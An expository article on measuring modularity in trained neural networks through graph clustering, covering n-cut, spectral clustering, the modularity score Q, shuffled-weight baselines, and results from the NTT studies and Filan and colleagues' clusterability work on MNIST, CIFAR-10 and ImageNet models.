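# Graph-clustering measures of modularity inside trained neural networks

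## How a neural network is turned into a graph and scored for modularity

A neural network is a program built from many small computing units, called neurons, and training on examples sets the strengths of the connections between them. In most networks, a single procedure adjusts all the connections at once to reduce the error of the final output, and nobody assigns different jobs to different groups of neurons. Such a network may still end up with parts that interact weakly enough for a person to study them one at a time. Researchers use graph-clustering measures of modularity to look for these parts. They represent the network as a graph, a set of points joined by links of different strengths, use an algorithm to sort the points into groups, and compute how much of the link strength runs between groups.

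The classic statement of the underlying idea is a 1962 essay by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, *The Architecture of Complexity*. Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. His example is a building with perfect outer insulation, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours each room has one temperature throughout, though the rooms still differ, and after a few days the whole building is at the same temperature. Once the temperature within each room is even, one thermometer per room is enough to track the remaining changes.

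Simon also pointed out that an observer loses little by describing a nearly decomposable system part by part, then adding the parts' summary effects on each other. A complex system without this property may largely escape understanding, because the observer would have to track every interaction among its elementary pieces. This problem is acute for people who want to inspect AI systems, since no one can read millions or billions of connection strengths directly. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) say modularity would help because an analyst could work out what each module does and combine the answers into an account of the whole. They score image classifiers with the n-cut, which is defined below.

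*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes dividing a network into understandable parts as a core open problem, because the obvious parts, such as single neurons, often don't correspond to any one function. Some designers build separate modules into a network, but *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) treats it as still an open question whether modules also emerge without such a design. Graph clustering can answer only part of this question, because it finds clusters, which are groups of neurons with strong links to one another. A cluster counts as a module only once someone has shown that it has its own function.

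### From weights or activations to a graph

Neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called the connection's weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

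Convolutional networks, which mostly process images, slide small grids of weights across the whole image. Each unit therefore produces a map of activations, called a channel, with one value per position. Each channel in one layer connects to each channel in the next through its own grid, often three weights by three, which is a slice of the kernel. Studies of modularity usually treat a whole channel as one neuron.

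Filan and colleagues represent each neuron as a node and link neurons in adjacent layers. The edge weight is the absolute value of the network weight between them. Weights of −2 and 2 both give an edge weight of 2, which makes sense if the aim is to measure interaction, because a neuron that strongly suppresses another affects it as much as one that strongly excites it. Between two channels, the edge weight is the L1 norm of the kernel slice, which is the sum of the absolute values of its nine entries. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, gave essentially similar results. The graph is undirected and omits biases. For convolutional networks, it also omits the input layer and the final fully connected layers.

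Building this graph requires no data, so it takes little compute, but this also limits what the graph can show. A large weight counts in full even if the neuron it comes from almost never fires. Doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and all its incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights also changes the graph, even though the network's output stays the same for every input. Edge weights are a reasonable but indirect measure of interaction.

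The other common graph is built from activations. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) run a network on held-out images, record each neuron's activations, and link each pair of neurons by their squared Spearman correlation. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it is high when the images that activate one neuron most also activate the other most, even if the relationship isn't linear. They use the values before the ReLU because, in their view, how far a value falls below zero still carries information about the image. For a channel, they first reduce the activation map to a single number, its L1 norm. Squaring the correlation removes its sign, so this graph too treats positive and negative associations alike.

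A correlation graph is much denser, because any two neurons can share an edge, even two in the same layer. Its edges also don't measure influence. Two neurons that both respond to vertical stripes will correlate strongly even if neither influences the other, and a neuron with hundreds of inputs may correlate only faintly with any one of them. Clusters in such a graph are sets of neurons that respond alike, which differ from Simon's weakly interacting parts. Researchers sometimes thin out the graph first. For example, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) keeps only the 20 strongest correlations of each unit, with their signs, in its graph of a language model.

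### Degree, volume and n-cut

A toy network with eight neurons can illustrate all the scores. It has two layers of four neurons, and in each layer two neurons belong to a left group and two to a right group. Every neuron in the first layer links to every neuron in the second, which makes 16 links. Links within a group have weight 1, and links between groups have weight 0.25.

A neuron's degree is the sum of the weights of its edges. Every neuron in the toy network has two edges of weight 1 and two of weight 0.25, so its degree is 2.5. A cluster's volume is the sum of its neurons' degrees, so each group of four has a volume of 10. An edge inside the cluster counts twice in the volume, once at each end, and an edge that leaves the cluster counts once.

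The normalized cut, or n-cut, takes each cluster in turn, divides the edge weight that leaves it by its volume, and adds up the results:

n-cut = (weight leaving cluster 1 ÷ volume of cluster 1) + … + (weight leaving cluster k ÷ volume of cluster k)

Each neuron in the toy network has 0.5 of edge weight running to the other group, so 2 leaves each group in total. The n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. A low value means well-separated clusters. (Some texts put a factor of one half in front of the sum, which halves all the values.)

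Because the sum has one term per cluster, n-cuts with different numbers of clusters are not directly comparable. Dividing by k, the number of clusters, gives the crossing share, which is 0.2 in the toy network. Filan and colleagues interpret the crossing share as the probability that a link leads out of a cluster, when the cluster is chosen at random and the link is then chosen from the link ends attached to its neurons, with heavier links more likely. Von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) gives a closely related interpretation, in which a walker steps from point to point along the links and is more likely to follow heavy ones. Splitting a graph in two with a low n-cut means finding two regions that the walker seldom leaves, and in the toy network the walker changes groups on one step in five.

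Without the division by volume, the score would be the total weight of the links cut, and an algorithm could often do well by separating a single weakly linked neuron and calling the rest a cluster. In the toy network, separating one neuron from the other seven cuts 2.5 of edge weight, only slightly more than the 2 that the proper split cuts. But its n-cut is 1 + 2.5/17.5, or about 1.14. The first term is 1 because all of the lone neuron's links lead outside its cluster.

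If all 16 links instead have weight 1, every degree is 4 and each group has volume 16, of which 8 goes to the other group. The n-cut rises to 1 and the crossing share to 0.5. This is expected, because the groups no longer reflect any structure in the weights and each contains half of the neurons. With k clusters of equal volume in a graph without structure, the crossing share is 1 − 1/k and the n-cut is k − 1. An n-cut of 3 is therefore what such a graph gives with four clusters, but it would be remarkably low with twelve.

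### Finding the clusters: spectral clustering

The groups in the toy network were known in advance. In a trained network an algorithm has to find them, and finding the split with the lowest possible n-cut is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for large graphs. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem. Instead of giving each neuron a group label outright, it first gives each neuron a few ordinary numbers, chosen so that strongly linked neurons get similar ones. The version that Filan and colleagues use goes like this:

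1. Write the edge weights into a square table A, with one row and one column per neuron, and the degrees into a table D that is zero off the diagonal. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A. The normalized Laplacian is L with each row divided by the degree of its neuron.
2. Compute the first k eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that the matrix only stretches or shrinks; the factor is its eigenvalue. "First" means those with the smallest eigenvalues.
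3. Give each neuron its k entries from these lists as coordinates, so that it becomes a point in k-dimensional space.
4. Sort the points with k-means. This procedure starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

Simon's building helps explain why this works. The neurons correspond to cubicles, the edge weights to the rates at which heat passes between them, and each neuron's degree to its cubicle's capacity to hold heat. Each eigenvector is then a temperature pattern that fades without changing shape, and its eigenvalue is the speed at which it fades. A pattern that is even within rooms but differs between them fades slowly, because little heat gets through the walls. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues fade most slowly, so they show which cubicles share a room.

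For the toy network the eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 1 (four times), 1.6 and 2. The first belongs to the pattern with the same temperature everywhere, which never fades. The second belongs to the pattern that is +1 on the left group and −1 on the right group. Every other pattern fades at least two and a half times as fast. With these two eigenvectors as coordinates, all the left neurons are at one point and all the right neurons at another, so k-means separates the two groups. No division into k clusters has an n-cut below the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues. For two clusters that sum is 0.4, which equals the n-cut of the two groups, so no split into two has a lower n-cut. If all links are equal, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 (six times) and 2. No pattern except the constant one is slow to fade, and the split k-means returns is arbitrary.

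Real networks fall between these cases, where the method isn't guaranteed to find a good division. Von Luxburg describes ladder-shaped graphs, with some rungs missing, for which the best division cuts only two links. A simpler, unnormalized version of the algorithm instead splits the ladder lengthwise, and the number of links it cuts grows with the ladder's length. Studies report the n-cut of the clusters the algorithm found. A better division may exist, so a high n-cut can result from the algorithm's search as well as from the network's structure.

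The method also requires choosing k, the number of clusters. Filan and colleagues fix it at 12. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) applies the same kind of Laplacian to one layer of a trained network at a time. It estimates k instead, by listing the eigenvalues in order and finding the largest jump between neighbours. The jump separates slow patterns from fast ones, and the number of eigenvalues before it is the estimate of k.

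### The modularity score Q

Another family of methods does without a preset number of clusters. It comes from network science, where researchers speak of communities instead of clusters, and it rests on a score that Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced in 2004. The modularity score Q is the share of edge weight inside communities minus the share one would expect if links fell at random while every point kept its degree:

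Q = (edge weight inside communities ÷ total edge weight) − (sum over communities of the squared share of total volume)

The second term follows from picking two link ends at random. If a community holds a fraction *f* of all link ends, both picks fall in it with probability *f* squared. In the toy network the total edge weight is 10, of which 8 lies inside the two groups. Each group holds half of the link ends by weight, so the expected share is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and Q is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If all links had equal weight, the share inside the groups would also be 0.5 and Q would be 0. No other grouping would raise it. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) note in *Modularity and random graphs* that the maximum Q is zero for any graph in which every point of one layer links equally to every point of the other.

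| | Links of 1 inside, 0.25 across | All links of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of each neuron | 2.5 | 4 |
| Volume of each group | 10 | 16 |
| Edge weight leaving each group | 2 | 8 |
| n-cut | 0.4 | 1 |
| Crossing share | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Second-smallest eigenvalue | 0.4 | 1 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0 |

When the clusters have equal volumes, Q and the crossing share carry the same information. With k such clusters the crossing share is also the fraction of all edge weight that runs between clusters, so the fraction inside is 1 minus the crossing share. Each cluster holds 1/k of the volume, and k times 1/k² is 1/k. Hence

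Q = 1 − crossing share − 1/k

For the toy network, Q is 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3. Under this formula, two equal communities can never score above 0.5, even if no edges connect them. McDiarmid and Skerman prove the general bound that with k communities of any sizes, Q is at most 1 − 1/k. When volumes differ, the two scores can diverge, because the crossing share weights all clusters equally, whereas Q weights each in proportion to its volume.

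Finding the grouping with the highest Q is computationally hard as well, so researchers use approximate methods. The best known is the Louvain algorithm, introduced by Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. It starts with every point in its own community. It then goes through the points in turn, moving each into the neighbouring community that raises Q the most, if any does, until no single move helps. Next it shrinks each community to one point, adds up the links between communities, and repeats the process on the smaller graph. On a standard test case, the social network of a 34-member karate club, the first pass left six communities, the second left four, and the third changed nothing. Blondel and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a graph of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes.

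The Louvain algorithm has a flaw that went unnoticed for a decade. It can move a point that connects two halves of a community into another community because the move raises Q, leaving the two halves in one community with no link between them. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) reports tests in which up to 25 percent of Louvain's communities were poorly connected internally and up to 16 percent were disconnected. The paper introduces the Leiden algorithm, which adds a step before the shrinking. This step regroups the members of each community from scratch and can split the community into smaller, well-connected pieces. The paper also proves that every community Leiden returns is connected. Both algorithms accept a resolution parameter, a number that multiplies the expected share in Q. Raising it produces more and smaller communities.

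That parameter matters because plain Q can miss small communities. Fortunato and Barthélemy's 2007 paper *Resolution limit in community detection* gives the example of a ring of 30 groups of five points, where each point is linked to the other four in its group and a single link joins each group to the next. The 30 groups are the obvious communities. But treating them as separate gives a Q of 0.876, while merging them into 15 neighbouring pairs gives 0.888, so maximizing Q favours the pairs. In the formula for equal volumes, merging halves the crossing share from 2/22 to 1/22, which raises Q by 0.045, and doubles 1/k from 1/30 to 1/15, which lowers Q by only 0.033.

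The problem comes from the expected share, which depends on the size of the whole graph. In a large graph, two small groups would share almost no links by chance, so even one link between them counts as an excess. Fortunato and Barthélemy calculate that groups joined by single links may be merged when each has fewer than about √(L/2) links inside it, where L is the number of links in the whole graph. The ring has 330 links, so the limit is about 13, and each group has only 10. For groups with many links to the outside, the limit can be as high as L/4. Louvain's intermediate stages can partly avoid the problem. On this ring, Blondel and colleagues found that the first pass recovers all 30 groups and the second merges them in pairs.

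### Why a score needs a comparison

Fortunato and Barthélemy warn that a value of Q means nothing until it is compared with the value for a random graph of the same size. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral had shown why in 2004, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*. Graphs in which every pair of points has the same chance of a link have no communities by design, but they can still have a high Q. In such a graph with 200 points and a 2 percent chance of a link, each point has about four links, and a group of 29 points picked at random would have around 8 links inside it. Yet the graph can typically be divided into seven groups of about that size with about 36 links inside each. That puts some 250 of the roughly 400 links inside groups, for a Q of about 0.49, which is well above the 0.3 or 0.4 that Fortunato and Barthélemy mention as a common threshold for clear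 communities.

A random graph can have a high Q because there are so many ways to divide 200 points into groups that some fit chance patterns in the links very well, and an algorithm that maximizes Q selects for those. The effect is strongest in sparse graphs. McDiarmid and Skerman report the exact rate, correcting an estimate in the 2004 paper. They find that the best Q of a random graph falls in proportion to one over the square root of the average number of links per point. Removing nine in ten links at random would therefore raise the best Q about threefold without creating any real structure. These figures do not carry over directly to neural networks, which have layers and weighted links, but the same caution applies because many of the networks in this field have had most of their weights pruned (set to zero).

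A fair test also compares the network's Q with the Q that the same algorithm finds on a random graph, given the same amount of search. Comparing the algorithm's clusters with random groupings of the same neurons is too weak a test. McDiarmid and Skerman show that assigning nodes to groups at random gives a Q below zero on average in any graph, so almost any optimized grouping will score higher, including one found in a random graph.

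The usual baseline for a neural network's modularity score is a shuffled copy of the network. Filan and colleagues randomly shuffle the weights within each layer of the trained network, rebuild the graph, cluster it and compute its n-cut. They do this 50 times for most networks. For convolutional networks, they shuffle the edge weights between channels, which keeps every kernel slice intact and changes only which channels it connects. Each copy has the same weights in every layer as the original, including the same number of zeros, but in a different arrangement.

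Clusterability can then be measured in two ways. Absolute clusterability is how low the network's n-cut is. Relative clusterability is how far that n-cut lies below those of the shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues express it in standard deviations and as a p-value, the estimated probability that a shuffled copy would have an n-cut as low. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 copies gets a p-value of 1/51, just under 0.02. Pruning can increase absolute clusterability just by removing edges. The shuffled copies are equally sparse, so relative clusterability controls for this effect.

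The toy network is small enough to check every arrangement of its links. Its eight links of weight 1 and eight of weight 0.25 can fill the 16 places in 12,870 ways. Only 18 of these arrangements can reach an n-cut of 0.4 when divided in two, so a shuffled copy would match the original about once in 715 tries.

Shuffling is a stricter test than comparing a trained network with an untrained one, because an untrained network's weights have a different spread. But some neurons in a trained network have much larger weights than others in their layer, and shuffling evens out these differences, whereas the random baseline in Q keeps every neuron's degree the same. Part of the gap between a network and its shuffled copies, in either direction, may therefore come from a few neurons with very large or very small weights and have little to do with groups.

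## Community detection in small layered networks

Four years before Filan and colleagues compared networks with shuffled copies, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, used tools from network science to look for groups of neurons. In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, they wanted to turn a trained network into a map that a person could read, with a few communities in each layer and a few thick links between them. Their networks were small by today's standards, with at most 45 neurons in a layer.

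### Groups with no links inside them

Most community detection methods are designed to find communities with more internal links than external ones. Network scientists call networks with such communities assortative. In a layered network, neurons in the same layer are not linked to each other, so a community confined to one layer has only external links.

The groups in the toy network of the previous section did not have this problem because each one spanned both layers. Splitting them by layer gives four communities of two neurons each, with no links inside any of them, so the crossing share rises from 0.2 to 1 and Q falls from 0.3 to −0.25. Putting all eight neurons into a single community gives a higher Q, 0. A method that maximizes Q would therefore never return these four communities, even though they describe the network well.

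Watanabe and colleagues based their solution on a method that Newman and Leicht had published a decade earlier in *Mixture models and exploratory analysis in networks*. The method defines a group as a set of points with similar patterns of links to the rest of the network. Its members might link mostly to each other, or they might all link to the same few outsiders and never to each other. The method finds both kinds of group without the user specifying which to look for. On the karate club network, it recovered the two factions that the real club split into. Watanabe and colleagues extended it to layered networks by comparing both the incoming and the outgoing links of the neurons in a layer.

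### From weights to a map

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network with an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of all absolute weights to the training error. This pushes weights the network doesn't need towards zero.
2. Count a connection as a link if its absolute weight is at least a threshold ξ, and ignore it otherwise. Drop any neuron left without links.
3. Describe each community in a layer by its share of the layer's neurons and by two lists of probabilities. The first list gives the chance that a link into the community comes from each neuron in the layer before, and the second gives the chance that a link out of it goes to each neuron in the layer after.
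4. Fit these numbers, and the membership of each neuron, with an algorithm called expectation-maximization.
5. Join communities in adjacent layers by a single "bundled" link where enough links run between them.

The difficulty in step 4 is that the patterns depend on which neurons belong to which community, while the memberships depend on the patterns. Expectation-maximization starts from random patterns and alternates between the two. Given the current patterns, the probability that a neuron belongs to a community is proportional to

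(community's share of the layer) × (product of its incoming probabilities for the neuron's incoming links) × (product of its outgoing probabilities for the neuron's outgoing links)

The algorithm then uses these memberships to re-estimate the patterns. It counts links, weighting each neuron's contribution to a community by the neuron's probability of belonging to that community.

In the toy network, a threshold of 0.5 leaves only the eight strong links. If the first guess is that 30 percent of community 1's outgoing links go to each left neuron in the second layer and 20 percent to each right neuron, with the reverse for community 2, then a left neuron in the first layer, which links to both left neurons in the second, scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for community 1 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for community 2. Its probability of belonging to community 1 is 0.09/0.13, or 69 percent. Re-estimating the communities'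 link patterns sharpens them, and over the next three rounds the probability rises to 84, 96 and 99.8 percent.

The result can depend on the starting point, because the algorithm may settle on a local optimum. Watanabe and colleagues therefore ran it ten times for each layer, with 200 rounds per run, and kept the run with the best fit. They also chose the number of communities per layer themselves. The method returns that many groups or fewer even if the network has no communities, so communities in its output are not evidence of modularity.

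The main rule for bundling links compares the number of links between two communities with the number possible. A community of four neurons and one of five have 20 possible links between them, so a bundle requires at least six links at the threshold of 0.3 used in the experiments. The paper also gives a looser rule, under which one link is enough, and two stricter rules that keep only the densest bundles.

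To compute Q, Watanabe and colleagues needed a graph with links within layers, so they built one in which the edge weight between two neurons is the number of neurons linked to both. In the toy network with its eight strong links, the two left neurons of a layer share two neighbours, while a left and a right neuron share none. Q for the four communities is now 0.75, the maximum for four communities. If the threshold is low enough to keep all 16 links, Q drops to 0.08. It stays above zero because neurons in adjacent layers never share a neighbour, so the new graph always splits into separate pieces. Because of this, a slightly positive Q on such a graph is not evidence of groups.

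### Three networks inside one

Watanabe and colleagues first tested the method on data with a known structure. They drew three independent sets of 15 random inputs, passed each set through its own random network with one hidden layer, and merged the results into one dataset with 45 inputs and 45 outputs. They then trained a new network on 3,000 examples. This network had 45 neurons in each of its three layers, and its design did not specify which inputs belonged with which outputs. With the number of communities set to three per layer, the method recovered the three original networks.

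They then made the three source networks less independent by adding bundles of connections between randomly chosen communities in adjacent layers. The method still sorted the neurons almost correctly with up to seven extra bundles. With eight or more, it failed because communities in the same layer increasingly linked to the same neurons. The paper shows only one trained network for each number of bundles, so the exact breaking point may be partly due to chance.

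Seven extra bundles is a lot, because three communities in each of three layers allow only 18 bundles in total, and the three separate networks already use six. If each extra bundle joins a different pair, the seven fill more than half of the remaining twelve places. The method is evidently good at recognizing link patterns, but a network this interconnected is far from nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. The communities the method finds are sets of neurons with similar connections, and they may still interact strongly with the rest of the network.

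### Modularity and generalization error

The second experiment asked whether Q could help to judge how well training had gone. Generalization error is a network's error on data it did not see in training. If the data consist of independent parts, connections between the parts can only fit noise, so networks with clearer communities should generalize better. Watanabe and colleagues tested this on smaller networks, with 15 neurons per layer and three independent groups of five inputs. They trained 300 networks for each of nine combinations of the penalty λ and the threshold ξ. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* gives these correlations between Q and generalization error:

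| Threshold ξ | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.000001 | λ = 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.24 | −0.23 | −0.17 |
| 0.3 | −0.43 | −0.58 | −0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | −0.44 | −0.55 |

Higher Q was correlated with lower error in eight of the nine settings. The strongest correlation was −0.61, which means Q accounts for at most about 37 percent of the variation in error. In the remaining setting, which combined the strongest penalty with the highest threshold, the correlation was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

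I would read these correlations cautiously, because Q also depends on how many links survive the threshold.

 

Overall, Q was lower for smaller values of λ and ξ, which Watanabe and colleagues attribute to more connections between the independent parts. But smaller values also leave more links of every kind, and denser graphs tend to have a lower Q even when their links are random. The number of links could also affect Q among the 300 networks at a single setting. A network that ended training with fewer unneeded links might have both a lower error and a higher Q, even if its links were arranged no more modularly. Comparing the networks with shuffled copies that had the same number of links could have distinguished the two explanations. Filan and colleagues note that neither this paper nor its successors show trained networks to be more modular than untrained ones or than networks with the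 same weights in each layer.

The correlation also depended on how independent the inputs were. In a test at one setting (λ = 0.000001, ξ = 0.3), Watanabe and colleagues mixed the first group of inputs into the other two in a proportion α. The correlation was −0.58 with no mixing and −0.72 at α = 0.1, and it stayed near −0.6 up to α = 0.5. It then weakened to about −0.33 at 0.6 and 0.7, was near zero at 0.8 (−0.014) and turned slightly positive at 0.9 (0.14). They reason that a well-trained network does not have to separate groups of inputs that carry much the same information.

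Real data usually resemble the later part of that range. The third experiment used 1,905 records of Japanese municipalities, half for training and half for testing. The network had to predict 18 statistics, such as the numbers of births, marriages and unemployed people, from 24 others, such as total population and the number of commuters. Across 300 trained networks, the correlation between Q and generalization error was −0.028. This fits the result for dependent inputs, since most of these statistics rise with the size of the municipality.

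Watanabe and colleagues also mapped the network with the lowest error, using five communities per layer. One chain of communities predicted the numbers of single, nuclear-family and elderly households from the working-age population, the number of general households and the number of executives. This grouping is plausible, but unlike the synthetic data, the real data had no known answer to check it against. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that network analysis had no statistical test for such a structure, and that some communities change with the data and the analyst.

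### What each community does

The maps showed which communities were linked, but not how much each community mattered, and they changed greatly with the threshold for bundles. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) replaced the bundles with two measurements of a community's role. To measure an input's effect on a community, the researchers fixed that input at its average over the training data and recorded how much the outputs of the community's neurons changed. To measure the community's effect on the network's outputs, they fixed all of its neurons at their averages and recorded the change in each output. The second measurement is a form of ablation, since it removes the information the community carries about the particular example. The new method also distinguished positive from negative weights when sorting neurons into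 communities.

On data from three independent networks, each community responded mainly to the inputs of one network and affected mainly that network's outputs. The results were less clear for a network that sorted small images into ten kinds of diagram, such as hearts, arrows and crosses. One community in the last hidden layer served mainly to recognize a ribbon shape, using pixels at the top centre of the image. But several communities in the same layer used similar pixels or contributed to similar outputs, so their specific roles were hard to identify. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that such communities may be redundant and that fewer would be enough. They had set the number at ten per layer and chosen a different weight threshold for each dataset, from 0.3 for the synthetic data down to 0.0005 for a network that predicted vegetable prices. Without random groups of the same size for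 comparison, the measurements can't show that the communities were unusually specialized.

The team's next methods did not use links. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, measured the same two kinds of effect for every neuron and grouped neurons with similar effects, even across layers. This again recovered three independent networks, but the analyst still had to choose the number of groups. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, objected that the groups found by the earlier methods could change greatly with that number, and that there was no criterion for choosing the best one. The paper instead proposed building a tree of clusters, starting with each neuron alone and repeatedly merging the most similar clusters until one remains.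 An analyst can read the tree at any level of detail, but it doesn't show which level is right.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, dealt with the missing links differently, by linking every pair of neurons within a layer according to how similarly the two function. They then searched for the grouping with the highest Q. Four of their similarity measures were "upstream", based on how neurons respond to inputs, and four were "downstream", based on how neurons affect the output or the error. In 249 small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, measures of the same type usually produced similar groupings, but the groupings from upstream measures had little in common with those from downstream measures.

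This is a problem for the 2017 method, which looks for a single grouping that fits both incoming and outgoing links. The conflict could not arise in data from three independent networks, where each group of inputs has its own outputs. The evidence is indirect, because Lange and colleagues compared activations and sensitivities instead of links. However, they also repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks, a kind of baseline that the NTT studies lacked. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in the untrained networks, so training cannot have produced that part of it.

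## Spectral clustering of image classifiers' weights

The NTT studies had no baseline, so they could not show whether training makes a network more modular than chance would. Filan and colleagues added one, and they narrowed their claim over time. The first version of their paper, from March 2020, was titled *Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*. In June it became *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which restricted the claim to networks with most of their weights set to zero. In March 2021 they replaced the paper with *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, where they conclude only that clusters in the weights give reason to hope that networks are also modular in some sense.

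Even in pruned networks, the way training arranged the weights had only a small effect on n-cut. The 2020 work split each multi-layer perceptron, a network in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, into four clusters and compared it with 320 shuffled copies. For ten pruned perceptrons trained on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, Filan and colleagues report an average n-cut of 2.000, against 2.042 for the copies. Seven of the ten had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their copies, which would almost never happen by chance. But on average, 50 percent of the edge weight at a cluster led out of it, against 51 percent in the copies (n-cut divided by the four clusters).

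### Networks trained without special settings

The main experiments of 2021 use 12 clusters and 50 shuffled copies per network. The perceptrons have 784 inputs, one per pixel, four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and ten outputs, one per digit. Their graphs include the inputs and outputs, so the algorithm clusters 1,818 neurons. Filan and colleagues trained five networks in each setting. The simplest setting has no dropout, pruning or penalty on the weights, all of which can change the scores a great deal. Perceptrons trained this way classified 98 percent of the test digits correctly.

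The team ran the same test on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits, and on small convolutional networks with three layers of 64 channels. They also trained a larger convolutional network, a version of VGG-16, to sort CIFAR-10's small colour photographs into ten classes. The table shows averages over the five networks in the plain setting.

| Network and data | n-cut before training | n-cut after training | n-cut of shuffled copies | Crossing share, trained | Crossing share, shuffled | Networks below all 50 copies |
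|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 10.2–10.4 | 10.02 | 10.17 | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 10.2–10.4 | 9.88 | 10.08 | 82.4% | 84.0% | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.90–10.95 | 10.69 | 10.67 | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 10.90–10.95 | 10.64 | 10.67 | 88.7% | 88.9% | 1 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.45–8.63 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 68.2% | 31.8% | 0 of 5 |

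A random split into 12 clusters of equal volume has an n-cut of 11 and a crossing share of 92 percent. The perceptrons trained on digits reach 10.02, or about 84 percent. Most of that improvement does not depend on training, since untrained perceptrons already score between 10.2 and 10.4 because the algorithm exploits chance patterns in their random weights. Training also changes the spread of the weights, which lowers the n-cut of shuffled copies of the trained networks to 10.17. Only the remaining drop, from 10.17 to 10.02, comes from the arrangement of the weights, and it is about a seventh of the total drop from 11.

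That last step is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The shuffled copies' n-cuts have a standard deviation of only 0.035, so the trained networks' n-cuts are about four standard deviations below the copies' average. The copies vary so little because each has about 400,000 connections, and chance fluctuations in so many weights mostly cancel out. In a graph this large, even a slight regularity in the weights will be statistically significant.

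The small convolutional networks fail the test. Training lowered their n-cuts, which raised their absolute clusterability, but their shuffled copies had equally low n-cuts. The distribution of the weights therefore explains the whole gain. One of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of its copies, but this is weak evidence of clusterability, because with five networks per dataset, chance alone would produce at least one such result about one time in ten. The graphs are also small, with only 192 channels and two sets of connections.

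Surprisingly, the trained VGG networks have more than twice the n-cut of their shuffled copies, making them less modular by almost 19 standard deviations. The one-sided p-value doesn't reflect this, because it counts only how many copies score as low as the trained network. A likely explanation is that a few channels carry most of the weight. Suppose two layers of 100 channels have 100 very heavy links between them, and training has concentrated these on ten channels in each layer. The heavy links then form one dense block, which no algorithm can divide without cutting many of them. Shuffling scatters them to an average of one per channel, so they form many small pieces with almost nothing between them. The copies would then get a low n-cut because they resemble sparse random graphs, which divide easily by chance.

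If that is right, the gap between 8.19 and 3.82 is mainly evidence that the weights are concentrated, and weak evidence about whether the VGG has parts. The comparison with untrained networks is also unclear. Filan and colleagues judge that training without pruning did not make the VGGs more clusterable than before, although the trained networks' average of 8.19 is slightly below the range of 8.45 to 8.63 for untrained ones.

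### Six ImageNet models

Filan and colleagues also measured six large networks, one per architecture, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took the weights from a public software package. Clustering was less stable on graphs this large, so they ran k-means from 100 random starts instead of the usual ten and compared each model with 100 shuffled copies. In the table, the crossing shares and the percentage gap are calculated from the published n-cuts, and accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model's top prediction is correct.

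| Model | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies (mean ± standard deviation) | p-value | Crossing share, trained | Crossing share, shuffled | n-cut below copies by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 0.01 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 5.0% | 70.8% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 ± 0.043 | 0.01 | 61.1% | 63.8% | 4.2% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 0.01 | 65.8% | 70.9% | 7.2% | 68.2% |
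| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 0.01 | 52.7% | 53.1% | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 0.01 | 34.4% | 34.9% | 1.4% | 74.8% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 0.02 | 24.2% | 24.5% | 1.1% | 77.6% |

All six models pass. With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and five of the models reach it. Inception-V3's p-value is 0.02 because one copy scored as low as the model did.

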